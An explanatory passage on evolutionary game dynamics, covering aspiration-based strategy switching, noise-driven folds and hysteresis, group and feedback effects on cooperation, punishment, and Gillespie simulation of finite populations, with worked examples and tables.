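At zero noise, a player switches if their average payoff is below m and stays put if it is above. The movement of x depends only on who is dissatisfied:

| Who is dissatisfied | dx/dt | What happens to x |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators only | -x | falls |
| Defectors only | 1 - x | rises |
| Everyone | 1 - 2x | moves towards one half |
| Nobody | 0 | stays where it is |

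Aguilar-Janita and colleagues distinguish four kinds of end state. The first is consensus, in which everyone chooses the same strategy. Full cooperation is stable if T < m < R, because cooperators are then satisfied and a lone defector is not. Full defection is stable if S < m < P. Under copying, full cooperation requires only T < R and full defection only S < P, so the aspiration adds the condition that m must lie between the two payoffs. In the running example at h = 0, copying makes both kinds of consensus stable. No single aspiration does, since full cooperation needs m between 0.5 and 1 and full defection needs m between -0.5 and 0.

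In one state, half the population cooperates (x = 1/2) and everyone is dissatisfied. This state is stable if both strategies earn less than the aspiration level m at that mixture.

In an absorbing state, everyone is satisfied and nobody switches. These states usually fill a whole range of x, and a population that enters the range stops there.

A discontinuous state is a value of x at which dx/dt jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero. Suppose cooperators are dissatisfied over some range below one half, while defectors are satisfied only above x = 0.3. Cooperation then rises towards 0.3 from below and falls towards it from above.

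### A population with three possible destinations

Two drivers picking a side of the road play a game in which each gains 1 if they choose the same strategy and loses 2 if they choose different ones. So R = P = 1 and S = T = -2, and with m = 0 this is case I with σ = τ = -2.

A cooperator earns x - 2(1 - x) = 3x - 2 on average, which is positive when x exceeds 2/3. A defector earns (1 - x) - 2x = 1 - 3x, which is positive when x is below 1/3. This divides the starting values into three ranges:

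- Below 1/3, only cooperators are dissatisfied, and the population ends in full defection.
- Between 1/3 and 2/3, everyone is dissatisfied, and it ends in an even mixture.
- Above 2/3, only defectors are dissatisfied, and it ends in full cooperation.

When players copy each other, the same game has a single border between outcomes, at x = 1/2. When they judge their payoff against an aspiration, populations starting at x = 0.49 and x = 0.51 both end at x = 1/2, while those starting at 0.32 and 0.34 end in different states.

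If players earn more when they choose different strategies, with R = P = -1 and S = T = 2, the thresholds stay at 1/3 and 2/3, but everyone is satisfied when the population is between them. A population that starts in this range does not change, while one that starts outside it moves to the nearer threshold and stops. This is case III with σ = τ = 2.

### How noise removes the extreme states

With any noise at all, some satisfied players switch, so full defection and full cooperation are no longer steady states. In the matching game each is replaced by a nearby state with a few players of the other type. As noise grows, these two states move towards the middle, and each approaches an unstable state:

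| Noise θ | Mostly defecting state | Border | Even mixture | Border | Mostly cooperating state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.18 | none | none | 0.50 | none | none |

The outer states disappear in two fold bifurcations at θ ≈ 0.178, where x is about 0.18 and 0.82. The population then moves to the even mixture. Because the even mixture is stable at every noise level, lowering the noise again does not restore the old state.

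Aguilar-Janita and colleagues call this a hybrid phase transition because it combines features of continuous and discontinuous ones. The share of cooperators in the mostly defecting state rises by about 5 percentage points between θ = 0.15 and θ = 0.17, and by another 7 as θ increases by a further 0.008. This steepening is typical near a continuous transition, but the share then jumps from 18 to 50 per cent. Every fold combines steepening with a jump, including those under logit choice. The aspiration model produces this combination without a network.

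Noise affects the other end states differently. It replaces a discontinuous state with an ordinary stable state nearby. An absorbing range becomes a region of slow drift, because satisfied players now switch occasionally. At low noise, the drift can be so slow that the population appears to be at rest.

### The prisoner's dilemma as aspirations rise

Aguilar-Janita and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, S = -0.5 and T = 1.5. This is a donation game in which a cooperator gives up 0.5 so that the partner gains 1.5, so when players copy each other without mutation, any mixed population ends in full defection.

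With an aspiration and no noise, cooperators are satisfied if 1.5x - 0.5 exceeds m, and defectors are satisfied if 1.5x exceeds m. A population starting at x0 therefore stays there until m reaches 1.5x0 - 0.5. Above that level cooperators start to defect, and x falls until defectors are dissatisfied too, at x = 2m/3. (If m is negative, defectors are always satisfied and cooperation falls to zero.) The table shows the final percentage of cooperators:

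| Aspiration m | Start at 10% | Start at 50% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| -0.1 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The point at which cooperation drops abruptly depends on its starting level. In a population that starts at 50 per cent cooperation, it drops to 17 per cent at m = 0.25. In one that starts at 90 per cent, it drops to 50 per cent at m = 0.85. After the drop in the first population, a higher aspiration raises cooperation, because defectors become dissatisfied and try cooperating. Cooperation reaches one half at m = 0.75 and rises no further.

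Weak noise eventually removes the dependence on initial conditions, but this can take a very long time. At m = 0.5, long-run cooperation is close to 33 per cent. A population that starts at 90 per cent cooperation takes about 43 units of time to fall below one half at noise θ = 0.05, about 2,600 at θ = 0.03 and about 600,000 at θ = 0.02. A study that stopped after 200 units would therefore find about 90 per cent cooperation at θ = 0.03 and 33 per cent at θ = 0.05. This difference would look like a jump caused by noise, although the steady states are nearly the same. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues point out that 200 units is comparable to the length of typical social experiments, so the high-cooperation states matter in practice even though they are metastable.

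At θ = 0.1 the population settles much sooner, and the long-run level of cooperation falls and then rises as the aspiration m increases. It approaches 50 per cent when m is extremely low, because all players are then almost equally satisfied and switch equally rarely. It is 24 per cent at m = -1, 16 per cent at m = 0, 33 per cent at m = 0.5 and close to 50 per cent at m = 1.5.

### What an even mixture means when nobody is satisfied

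At high aspirations, every player is dissatisfied and switches strategy at each opportunity, and half the population cooperates at any moment. In an absorbing state at x = 1/2, half the players also cooperate, but no one switches, so the two situations can be distinguished by counting switches.

The timing of revisions also matters. If players revise their strategies one at a time, the share of cooperators settles at one half. If they all revise at once, a population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators alternates between 90 and 10 per cent, averaging one half over time.

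*Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality in social games on complex networks with aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) compares simultaneous and one-at-a-time strategy revision among players who meet only their network neighbours. Simultaneous revision, the more common design in experiments with people, produces substantial cooperation in the paper's prisoner's dilemma when noise is low and aspirations are moderate. Results from a model in which players revise one at a time may therefore not apply to a laboratory game played in rounds.

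### The running example as aspirations rise

Aguilar-Janita and colleagues' stag hunt has the payoffs of the running example at h = 0. Cooperators are satisfied if 1.5x - 0.5 exceeds m, as before, but defectors now earn only 0.5x. Without noise, the final percentages are:

| Aspiration m | Start at 10% | Start at 70% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| -0.2 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 70 | 90 |
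| 0.4 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When m is between 0.5 and 1, defectors are dissatisfied whatever the others do, and full cooperation is stable. A population reaches full cooperation only if x0 exceeds (2m + 1)/3, which is 0.73 at m = 0.6, whereas under copying x0 only needs to exceed 0.5. Populations that start too low end in an even mixture, not in full defection as they do under copying.

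At noise θ = 0.1, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues find that cooperation is highest when the aspiration m is about 0.5. Solving their equation at this noise level shows a hysteresis loop within the peak. Cooperation is 16 per cent at m = 0, 50 per cent at m = 0.25 and 98 per cent at m = 0.4, whatever its initial level. If m continues to rise slowly, cooperation stays high until m reaches about 0.61, then drops from 91 to 51 per cent. If m then falls, cooperation stays between 51 and 58 per cent until m reaches about 0.45, where cooperation jumps back to 98 per cent.

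Noise can also create a jump to cooperation. Suppose m = 0.4 and 10 per cent of the population cooperates at the start. Without noise, cooperation rises to 50 per cent and stops, because everyone is dissatisfied. As the noise level θ increases, this mixture rises to 54 per cent cooperation and then vanishes in a fold at θ ≈ 0.058. Above that level, nearly everyone ends up cooperating. More noise gradually reduces cooperation, to 98 per cent at θ = 0.1 and 63 per cent at θ = 0.2. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues describe this kind of result as a constructive effect of weak noise.

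The jump occurs because defectors are more dissatisfied than cooperators with the same payoff. At x = 1/2 both earn 0.25, which is 0.15 below the aspiration. The rule divides this shortfall by 0.9 for cooperators and 0.4 for defectors, so defectors are more than twice as dissatisfied. With a little noise, some cooperators keep their strategy while nearly all defectors switch. Once x passes 0.6, cooperators are satisfied and cooperation spreads to almost everyone.

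This result depends on how the model scales dissatisfaction. If players responded to the undivided shortfall, exactly half the population would end up cooperating at every noise level. The evidence that noise creates jumps is therefore weaker than the evidence that it removes them.

Even in a harmony game, a population can fail to reach full cooperation if aspirations are low. With R = 1, S = T = 0.5 and P = 0, cooperators always earn 0.5 more than defectors, and copying leads to full cooperation. But if the aspiration m is below zero, every player is satisfied, and without noise a population with 10 per cent cooperators stays at 10 per cent. An aspiration between 0.5 and 0.75 leads to full cooperation from any start.

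### Why earlier models found a single outcome

Most earlier work on aspirations studied high noise, or weak selection, where payoffs barely affect choices. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2014) analyses a well-mixed population in which players respond to the unscaled gap between payoff and aspiration. Under weak selection, the average share of cooperators does not depend on the aspiration, and cooperation is more common than defection if R + S > T + P, the condition for cooperation to be risk dominant. Copying favours the same strategy in two-player games.

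The aspiration drops out because, at high noise, the chance of switching changes almost linearly with the gap. Raising m makes cooperators and defectors switch more often by the same amount. What remains is the payoff difference, and the steady state is approximately

x = 1/2 + D(1/2)/(8θ)

This formula gives one steady state, so it cannot show the folds, absorbing states or dependence on the start that appear at low noise.

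*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* extends the weak-selection result to networks and to players with different aspirations. The risk-dominant strategy is still favoured, unless aspirations depend on the player's current strategy. In that case, cooperation can prevail in a prisoner's dilemma if players expect more when they defect. The agreement across populations may not hold at low noise, because a condition derived for weak selection can fail when selection is strong (*Individualised aspiration dynamics*).

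*The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1999) examines when adjusting the aspiration through learning or selection leads to an efficient outcome. Its players act without noise, repeating a move if it earned at least their aspiration and changing it otherwise. In a later model, in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, Posch studied a large population with random opponents. If each player uses the current opponent's last payoff as the aspiration, the population can reach the highest payoff that all players can earn equally. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues keep the aspiration m fixed but cover noise levels from zero to high.

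The outcome also depends on what dissatisfied players do. *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate* (Lim and Wittek, 2018) compares two rules in a donation game. Under the standard rule, satisfied players keep their strategy and dissatisfied players switch, and cooperation remains below one half. Under the alternative rule, satisfied players defect to save the cost of cooperating, and dissatisfied players cooperate.

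Under the alternative rule without noise, defectors start cooperating when x is below m and cooperators start defecting when x exceeds m + c, so cooperation settles between these two values. With m = 0.8 and c = 0.1, it ends between 80 and 90 per cent, even though defection always pays more in this game. Lim and Wittek show that cooperation exceeds one half when m > (1 - c)/2, the average payoff in an even mixture. They chose this rule because it is the only one of 16 simple rules in which players act differently when satisfied and dissatisfied, and satisfied players avoid the cost of cooperating. They consider both criteria psychologically plausible, but this argument rests on intuition and does not show that people follow the rule.

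### A ceiling on cooperation under copying

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, prove that under a broad class of copying rules the long-run average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half. The players need not be alike, and may for example contribute different amounts to a common pot. The proof requires four conditions:

- In every mixed population, each defector earns more than each cooperator.
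- The chance of a switch depends only on current payoffs. It rises with the payoffs of those who already use the new strategy, never rises with anyone else's, and has no built-in preference for either strategy.
- If all payoffs were equal, their common value would not matter, and a population with more cooperators would not tend to become less cooperative than one with fewer.
- Mutation is equally likely to produce either strategy.

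The conditions on the update rule hold for the Fermi rule and for the Moran process, in which players copy role models drawn with probability proportional to fitness.

The proof compares the population with an imaginary one in which everyone earns the same. By symmetry, cooperators make up half of the imaginary population on average. The actual payoffs make every switch to defection at least as likely as in the imaginary population, and every switch to cooperation at most as likely. Since a less cooperative population never overtakes a more cooperative one on average, the average share of cooperators in the actual population cannot exceed that in the imaginary one.

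The ceiling applies even when each defector would gain by cooperating. Suppose four players in a public goods game can each contribute 1, and the pot is multiplied by six and split equally. If three contribute, they earn 3.5 each and the defector earns 4.5. The defector would earn 5 by contributing too. But the others see only that the defector earns more than they do, so copying spreads defection.

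Players who evaluate themselves can avoid this trap. Foster and colleagues test aspiration dynamics and introspection, in which a player compares their payoff with what they would earn after switching. They computed the long-run outcome of this kind of public goods game for two to eight players with unequal contributions, over a wide range of settings. The table shows how often average cooperation exceeded one half, where r is the factor by which the pot grows and N the number of players:

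| Update rule | r below N | r above N |
|---|---|---|
| Moran process | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi rule | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration | 0% | 90% |

The two self-evaluating rules therefore raise cooperation above one half only when r exceeds N, where contributors gain from their own contributions and there is no true social dilemma. Lim and Wittek's alternative rule exceeds one half even in a true dilemma, but it belongs to neither of Foster and colleagues' classes, because dissatisfied players respond by cooperating.

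The advantage of aspirations over copying also shrinks in larger groups. In simulations with r 30 per cent above N and up to 100 players, cooperation stays clearly above one half under introspection, while under aspiration dynamics it exceeds one half by a margin that narrows as N grows.

In the large populations with random pairs considered so far, one player's switch does not change what the others earn, so the strategy that earns more is also the better one to adopt. There is then no trap, and the first condition reduces to D(x) < 0 for every x, which holds in a prisoner's dilemma. The running example at h = 0 is a stag hunt, so the ceiling does not apply to it.

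## Why do group games and feedback on payoffs make jumps more likely?

In a two-player game with fixed payoffs, D(x) is a straight line, so a copying population without mutation or shocks has no folds. In larger groups, or when payoffs change with the share of cooperators, D(x) can curve and cross zero twice. Even without noise, a small change in payoffs can then make both crossings appear or vanish together, which is a fold. The equations below are replicator equations, which have the same steady states as the Fermi rule.

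### How groups bend the payoff advantage

Suppose players meet in random groups of N. Let d_k be the amount a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when k of the other N - 1 members cooperate. D(x) is the average of d_k over all the groups a player might meet. For pairs, d_0 = S - P and d_1 = R - T, so D(x) is again a straight line.

Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, find the possible outcomes by counting the sign changes in the sequence of gains d_0, d_1 and so on. The number of mixed steady states equals this count or is smaller by an even number. Full defection is stable if the first non-zero gain is negative, and full cooperation is stable if the last non-zero gain is positive. With one sign change there is exactly one mixed state, so no fold can occur. With two sign changes there are either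 two mixed states or none, and a fold separates the two cases.

For example, suppose each member of a group of five receives 1 if at least three members contribute, and contributing costs c. A contribution matters only if exactly two others contribute, so the gains are -c, -c, 1 - c, -c and -c. The payoff advantage is

D(x) = 6x²(1 - x)² - c

The first term peaks at 0.375, at x = 1/2. If c is above 0.375, contributions die out whatever the starting share of contributors. At c = 0.2, a mixture with 76 per cent contributors is stable, but a population reaches it only if more than 24 per cent contribute at the start. If c then rises past 0.375, the share of contributors collapses from about half to zero, and lowering c again does not restore it.

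If all five members must contribute, as in the minimum-effort games that experimenters use, a member gains from contributing only when the other four do too, and there is no fold. The border between the two outcomes is at a contributor share of c^(1/4), which is 0.67 at c = 0.2. In a group of two it would be 0.2.

### Group pressure that fades as cooperation spreads

Feedback can make D(x) nonlinear even when players meet in pairs. In Helbing and Lozano's model of adaptive group pressure, the population rewards mutual cooperation or penalizes players who defect against a cooperator. The pressure is strongest when everybody defects and disappears when everybody cooperates.

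Take the donation game, where D(x) = -c. The pressure raises R - T by 2K(1 - x), where K is its strength. This matters only when the partner cooperates, which has probability x, so

D(x) = -c + 2Kx(1 - x)

The product x(1 - x) is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Cooperation can therefore pay only if K exceeds K0 = 2c. At K0 a stable and an unstable mixture appear together at x = 1/2. Above it they lie at

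x = [1 ± √(1 - 2c/K)]/2

With c = 1, the unstable and stable states are at about 0.21 and 0.79 when K = 3, and at about 0.05 and 0.95 when K = 10. For prisoner's dilemmas in general, Helbing and Lozano's formula for the fold simplifies to K0 = (√(P - S) + √(T - R))²/2.

Full defection is stable at every K because a population without cooperators has no mutual cooperation to reward and no defection against cooperators to fine. Full cooperation is unstable because the pressure vanishes when everyone cooperates. Stronger pressure helps a defecting population only by reducing the number of cooperators it needs to escape defection. A constant fine F on defecting against a cooperator would instead produce a stag hunt with D(x) = Fx - c, in which full cooperation is stable if F exceeds c. Helbing and Lozano derive their result from the replicator equation, so it applies to well-mixed populations.

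### Feedback without a fold

The feedback in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* bends D(x) but, as noted earlier, produces no folds. The usual payoff table applies when everybody cooperates. When everybody defects, the payoffs of cooperators and defectors swap places, and in between the table is a weighted average. The payoff advantage becomes

D(x) = (2x - 1)[(R - T)x + (S - P)(1 - x)]

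This is a quadratic, but the factor 2x - 1 keeps one steady state at x = 1/2 whatever the payoffs. The other mixed state is the root of the term in square brackets. It crosses x = 1/2 at T = R + S - P without either state vanishing. At T = R it crosses x = 1, and full cooperation changes stability.

With R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, the moving state is at x = 1/(T - 2), and the two crossings are at T = 3 and T = 4:

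| Temptation T | Stable states | Border between basins |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | 0 and 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5.0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.33 |

A population that starts at 60 per cent cooperation ends at a level that declines smoothly from 100 to 50 per cent as the temptation to defect, T, rises from 3 to 4. A population that starts at 45 per cent ends in full defection until T reaches about 4.22, where the border between the two outcomes drops below 45 per cent. Above that value of T, it ends at 50 per cent cooperation. The outcome for this second population therefore jumps without a fold, and a greater temptation to defect produces more cooperation.

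These results hold in a well-mixed population. The paper also simulates 10,000 players on a square grid, where each player interacts with four neighbours. The numbers differ considerably from the equation's, although the paper describes the outcome as agreeing with the theory. At T = 2, the equation puts the border at 50 per cent initial cooperation, but populations on the grid reach full cooperation from starts just above 10 per cent. Once T passes 3, cooperation on the grid falls sharply to about 18 per cent, while the equation predicts a gradual decline for a cooperating population.

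### Feedback that stabilises a mixture or causes cycles

Feedback can also remove dependence on the starting point. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, let the payoffs move along a line from one game to another as x rises. Suppose R = 1 and P = 0 throughout, while T rises from 0 to 2 and S falls from 0.2 to -1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The population moves from a harmony game towards a prisoner's dilemma, and

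D(x) = 0.2(1 - x)² - x²

This falls steadily and crosses zero at x = 0.31, so every mixed population settles there. At that point T is 0.62 and S is -0.17, so the game is a stag hunt. If those payoffs were fixed, x = 0.31 would be the unstable border between full defection and full cooperation. With feedback it is stable, because any rise in cooperation immediately makes defection more attractive.

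Quetti and colleagues call such cases "chimera games". An observer who measured the payoffs at one moment and treated them as fixed would wrongly expect the population to leave the mixture. When the feedback runs the other way, from any of the four games towards a harmony game, every mixed steady state is unstable.

If payoffs respond to past levels of cooperation, a long enough delay makes cooperation oscillate. Oscillations are impossible when dx/dt depends only on the current x, because a population moving up through some value of x can never move down through it. In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) give each pair of players an environment that cooperation improves, and a better environment favours defection. In a well-mixed population, this produces either sustained oscillations or two stable states, full cooperation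 and full defection. On networks, the density of connections helps determine whether cooperation settles or oscillates.

### Synergy and discounting

In the standard public goods game, each contribution adds the same amount to the pot. *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, 2005) relaxes this assumption. The first cooperator in a group adds a benefit b, and each further cooperator adds w times as much as the previous one. Each contribution therefore adds more than the last if w is above 1 (synergy) and less if w is below 1 (discounting). All N members share the total equally, and each cooperator pays a cost c.

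A player who contributes alongside k other cooperators receives an extra bw^k/N. Averaged over random groups, the payoff advantage is

D(x) = (b/N)(1 - x + wx)^(N-1) - c

Let r = b/c. Full defection is stable if r is below N, and full cooperation is stable if r exceeds N/w^(N-1). In groups of five:

| Factor w | What happens as r rises |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (discounting) | cooperation rises smoothly from 0 at r = 5 to 100% at r = 12.2 |
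| 1 (standard game) | jumps from 0 to 100% at r = 5, from any mixed start |
| 1.2 (synergy) | both extremes are stable between r = 2.4 and r = 5 |

With synergy, a population must start with more than 68 per cent cooperators to reach full cooperation at r = 3, but with only more than 29 per cent at r = 4.

Larger groups widen the range of r/N in which the initial level of cooperation affects the outcome. At w = 1.2, full defection and full cooperation are both stable for r/N between 0.83 and 1 in pairs, between 0.48 and 1 in groups of five, and between 0.19 and 1 in groups of ten. There is still no fold, because D(x), though curved, only rises or only falls and so crosses zero at most once. The game behaves like a stag hunt under synergy and like a snowdrift game under discounting.

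### Mixing synergy with discounting

A fold becomes possible when a population plays both kinds of game. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, study players who meet in groups of three with probability q and in pairs otherwise. Let w2 be the factor for pairs and w3 the factor for groups of three. If both factors are above 1, or both below, there is at most one mixed state. If one is above 1 and the other below, D(x) can fall and then rise, and two mixed states can meet at

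x = [3(1 - q)(1 - w2) - 4q(w3 - 1)] / [4q(w3 - 1)²]

provided that this value lies between 0 and 1. Take q = 0.1, w2 = 0.5 and w3 = 2.7, so that contributions in pairs have diminishing returns and those in the rarer groups of three reinforce each other strongly. Solving the equation gives four stages:

| Benefit-to-cost ratio r | Stable states |
|---|---|
| below 2.07 | full defection |
| 2.07 to 2.14 | a mixture |
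| 2.14 to 2.22 | a mixture and full cooperation |
| above 2.22 | full cooperation |

As r rises slowly, cooperation grows smoothly from zero to 58 per cent and then jumps to 100 per cent. If r then falls, cooperation stays at 100 per cent until r = 2.14, where it drops to 16 per cent. A researcher who saw only the smooth start might not expect the jump, which comes after r rises a further 7 per cent.

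Simulations with 12,000 well-mixed players match the equation. Llabrés and colleagues also simulated 2,400 players on hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two players. When every player takes part in the same number of games, the results stay close to the well-mixed prediction. Llabrés and colleagues attribute this to their copying rule and warn against treating such networks as equivalent to well-mixed populations in general.

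On hypergraphs with a few very well-connected hubs, cooperation begins at lower values of r, and jumps can appear where the equation predicts none. With q = 0.25, w2 = 0.5 and w3 = 1.5, the equation gives a smooth rise in cooperation from r = 2.18 to r = 2.67, but these networks also show jumps and several stable states. The outcome depends on where the first cooperators are. If 5 per cent of players cooperate at the start, cooperation takes over at a much smaller r when those players are the hubs than when they are the least connected players.

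Jumps can occur even when all groups have the same size. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models equal-sized groups, each randomly synergistic or discounting. With groups of five, r = 5.1, a 40 per cent chance of synergy, and synergy and discounting factors of 1.15 and 0.85, a well-mixed population settles at about 22 per cent cooperation if it starts below 69 per cent, and at full cooperation if it starts higher. Zhu and colleagues also find that a network makes it harder for cooperation to emerge when synergistic groups are rare.

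### Adding three-player games to a prisoner's dilemma

*Explosive Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Higher-Order Networks* (Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = -0.1, T = 1.1 and P = 0, in which cooperating earns 0.1 less than defecting whatever the other player does. It then replaces a fraction q of the games with three-player games. In these, cooperating still earns 0.1 less than defecting when the other two players make the same choice. When one of them cooperates and the other defects, cooperating earns more than defecting, by 0.5 in the paper's main example.

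A player in a three-player game faces one cooperator and one defector with probability 2x(1 - x). In that case cooperating gains 0.5 instead of losing 0.1, a difference of 0.6. The payoff advantage is therefore

D(x) = -0.1 + 1.2q x(1 - x)

This has the same form as the equation for group pressure, with c = 0.1 and K = 0.6q. The condition K = 2c puts the fold at q = 1/3. Below it, only full defection is stable. Above it, cooperation can survive if enough players cooperate at the start, a number that Civilini and colleagues call the critical mass:

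| Share of three-player games q | Critical mass | Stable level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 21% | 79% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% |

Civilini and colleagues simulated players on random hypergraphs, each in about 20 games. From populations of different sizes, they estimated that the jump in a very large population would occur at q = 0.334 ± 0.005. The critical mass also agreed well with the equation. On regular grids, cooperation could still survive but there was no bistability, so the jump and the critical mass hold in well-mixed populations and on random hypergraphs, but not on every network.

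*Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026) maps how cooperation changes when both S and q vary, with T still at 1.1. Cooperation rises smoothly from zero as S passes zero if q is below 1/11, but jumps if q is above 1/11. The smooth transition turns into a jump at S = 0, q = 1/11, which is a tricritical point. At S = 0, the jump grows from zero at q = 1/11 to 55 per cent at q = 0.2 and 73 per cent at q = 1/3.

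A line of folds runs from the tricritical point into negative S, passing through q = 0.25 at S = -0.05 and q = 1/3 at S = -0.1. Between this line and S = 0, the population is bistable. At q = 1/3, a defecting population with a few cooperators jumps to 73 per cent cooperation when S rises past zero, but cooperation then persists until S falls to -0.1.

Villegas and Meloni also show that these jumps can occur without group interactions. In their alternative model, every event involves at most two participants, but encounters leave short-lived memories. For example, the memory of a meeting between two cooperators can lead a defector to cooperate. The mean-field steady states are the same as in the group model, and simulations with 20,000 participants reproduced both the jump and the critical mass. An observed jump in cooperation is therefore not evidence that people interact in groups. Distinguishing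 the two explanations would require data on individual encounters.

Villegas and Meloni tested the jump in well-mixed populations and random hypergraphs. On a two-dimensional triangular grid, they tested only the smooth transition, which remained smooth but moved from S = 0 to S = 0.04 in pairwise games and S = 0.26 in three-player games. The two games also had different payoffs, so group size alone may not explain the difference.

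### Combining groups with feedback

Group games and feedback can together cause a jump that neither would cause alone. In Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, a pair or trio with fewer than two cooperators damages its environment. A defector who exploits a lone cooperator then earns e less. The cost of cooperating is again 0.1, but the gain from cooperating with one cooperator and one defector is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

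In this case, neither three-player games without feedback, whatever their share, nor feedback of e = 0.1 with only pairs gives cooperators an advantage over defectors. With both feedback and three-player games, solving the equation gives a fold at q ≈ 0.48, where a stable mixture appears with about 59 per cent cooperators.

Simulations with 5,000 players on random networks mostly match the equation when feedback is weak. At e = 0.8, the equation predicts that full defection stays stable at every q, but in the simulations cooperation becomes the only stable outcome when most games have three players. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from chance events and clusters of cooperators, which the equation leaves out.

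### Punishment

Punishment can produce hysteresis even though the payoff advantage remains a straight line. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, study a standard public goods game in groups of five, with a contribution of 1 and a multiplier r. Without punishment, D = r/5 - 1 whatever the share of cooperators, and the outcome switches at r = 5. Now suppose that cooperators punish with probability π. Fines cost a defector β in a group where everyone else punishes, and punishing costs a cooperator γ in a group where everyone else defects. Then

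D(x) = r/5 - 1 + π[βx - γ(1 - x)]

The new term gives the flat line a slope, so the game can become a stag hunt, as the prisoner's dilemma did under costly punishment. Full cooperation is stable if r exceeds 5(1 - πβ), and full defection is stable if r is below 5(1 + πγ). With β = 0.8, γ = 0.2 and π = 0.5, both are stable for r between 3 and 5.5. Without punishment, both thresholds are 5, so punishment lowers the r needed to maintain full cooperation but raises the r needed for cooperation to spread among defectors.

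Hintze and Adami tested this with 1,024 well-mixed players whose probabilities of cooperating and punishing evolved through copying and mutation. With punishment, cooperation took hold at an r of about 4.15, well below 5. When they slowly raised r and then lowered it, defection persisted far beyond 4.15 as r rose, and cooperation collapsed near 4.15 as r fell. A smaller hysteresis loop appeared even without punishment, where the equation predicts none, so part of the effect may be a lag that occurs whenever r changes at a finite speed.

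The simulations also show why punishment may not protect cooperation permanently. Once nearly everyone cooperates, there is almost nobody to punish, so willingness to punish no longer affects payoffs and drifts at random. If it drifts low enough, sustaining cooperation requires a higher r, and defectors can return. Hintze and Adami expect populations near the threshold to alternate between cooperation and defection.

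In one set of well-mixed simulations, cooperation begins to appear at r = 3.5 if punishment is effective and lowers the punisher's own payoff only a little. In spatial simulations by other researchers, it appears at r = 2. A lone cooperator in a well-mixed population meets mostly defectors, but in a spatial population its offspring settle next to it, so a single player can start a cluster that grows large enough to spread.

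## How closely do the formulas match simulations of large populations?

The mean-field equation closely matches simulations of large populations over limited times, with errors that shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of players. It fails over very long times because random fluctuations eventually move any finite population out of states that would last forever according to the equation. Depending on N and the noise, this can happen within a typical simulation or take far longer than any computer could run.

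### Simulating one revision at a time

With two strategies and random meetings, the number of cooperators, n, describes the whole population. It changes only when a defector starts to cooperate or a cooperator starts to defect. Under logit choice, if each player revises once per unit of time on average, the first change happens at rate (N - n)p and the second at rate n(1 - p), where N is the number of players and p is the probability that a revising player chooses cooperation.

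The standard way to simulate such a process is the Gillespie algorithm, which Daniel Gillespie published in 1976 for chemical reactions. Masuda and Vestergaard (2021), in *Gillespie algorithms for stochastic multiagent dynamics in populations and networks*, explain how it works:

1. Add up the rates of all possible events.
2. Draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution whose mean is one divided by the total rate.
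3. Pick the event, with a probability proportional to its rate.
4. Update the population and the rates, and repeat.

The time between revisions follows an exponential distribution because players revise at random moments, so the chance of a revision in the next instant does not depend on when the last one happened. The algorithm adds no approximation error, unlike a program that moves time forward in fixed steps.

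In the running example at h = 0 and θ = 0.125, with 10,000 players of whom 40 per cent cooperate, a revising player chooses cooperation with probability 0.31. Defectors become cooperators at a rate of about 1,860 per unit of time, and cooperators become defectors at about 2,760. The next switch comes after about 0.0002 time units on average, and with probability 60 per cent it turns a cooperator into a defector.

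### Why the equation tracks the simulation

In this example, the fraction of cooperators changes on average by (1,860 - 2,760)/10,000 = -0.09 per unit of time, which equals dx/dt in the mean-field equation. Chance adds an error of about √4,620/10,000, or 0.007, over one unit of time. With only 100 players, the error would be about 0.07, nearly as large as the change.

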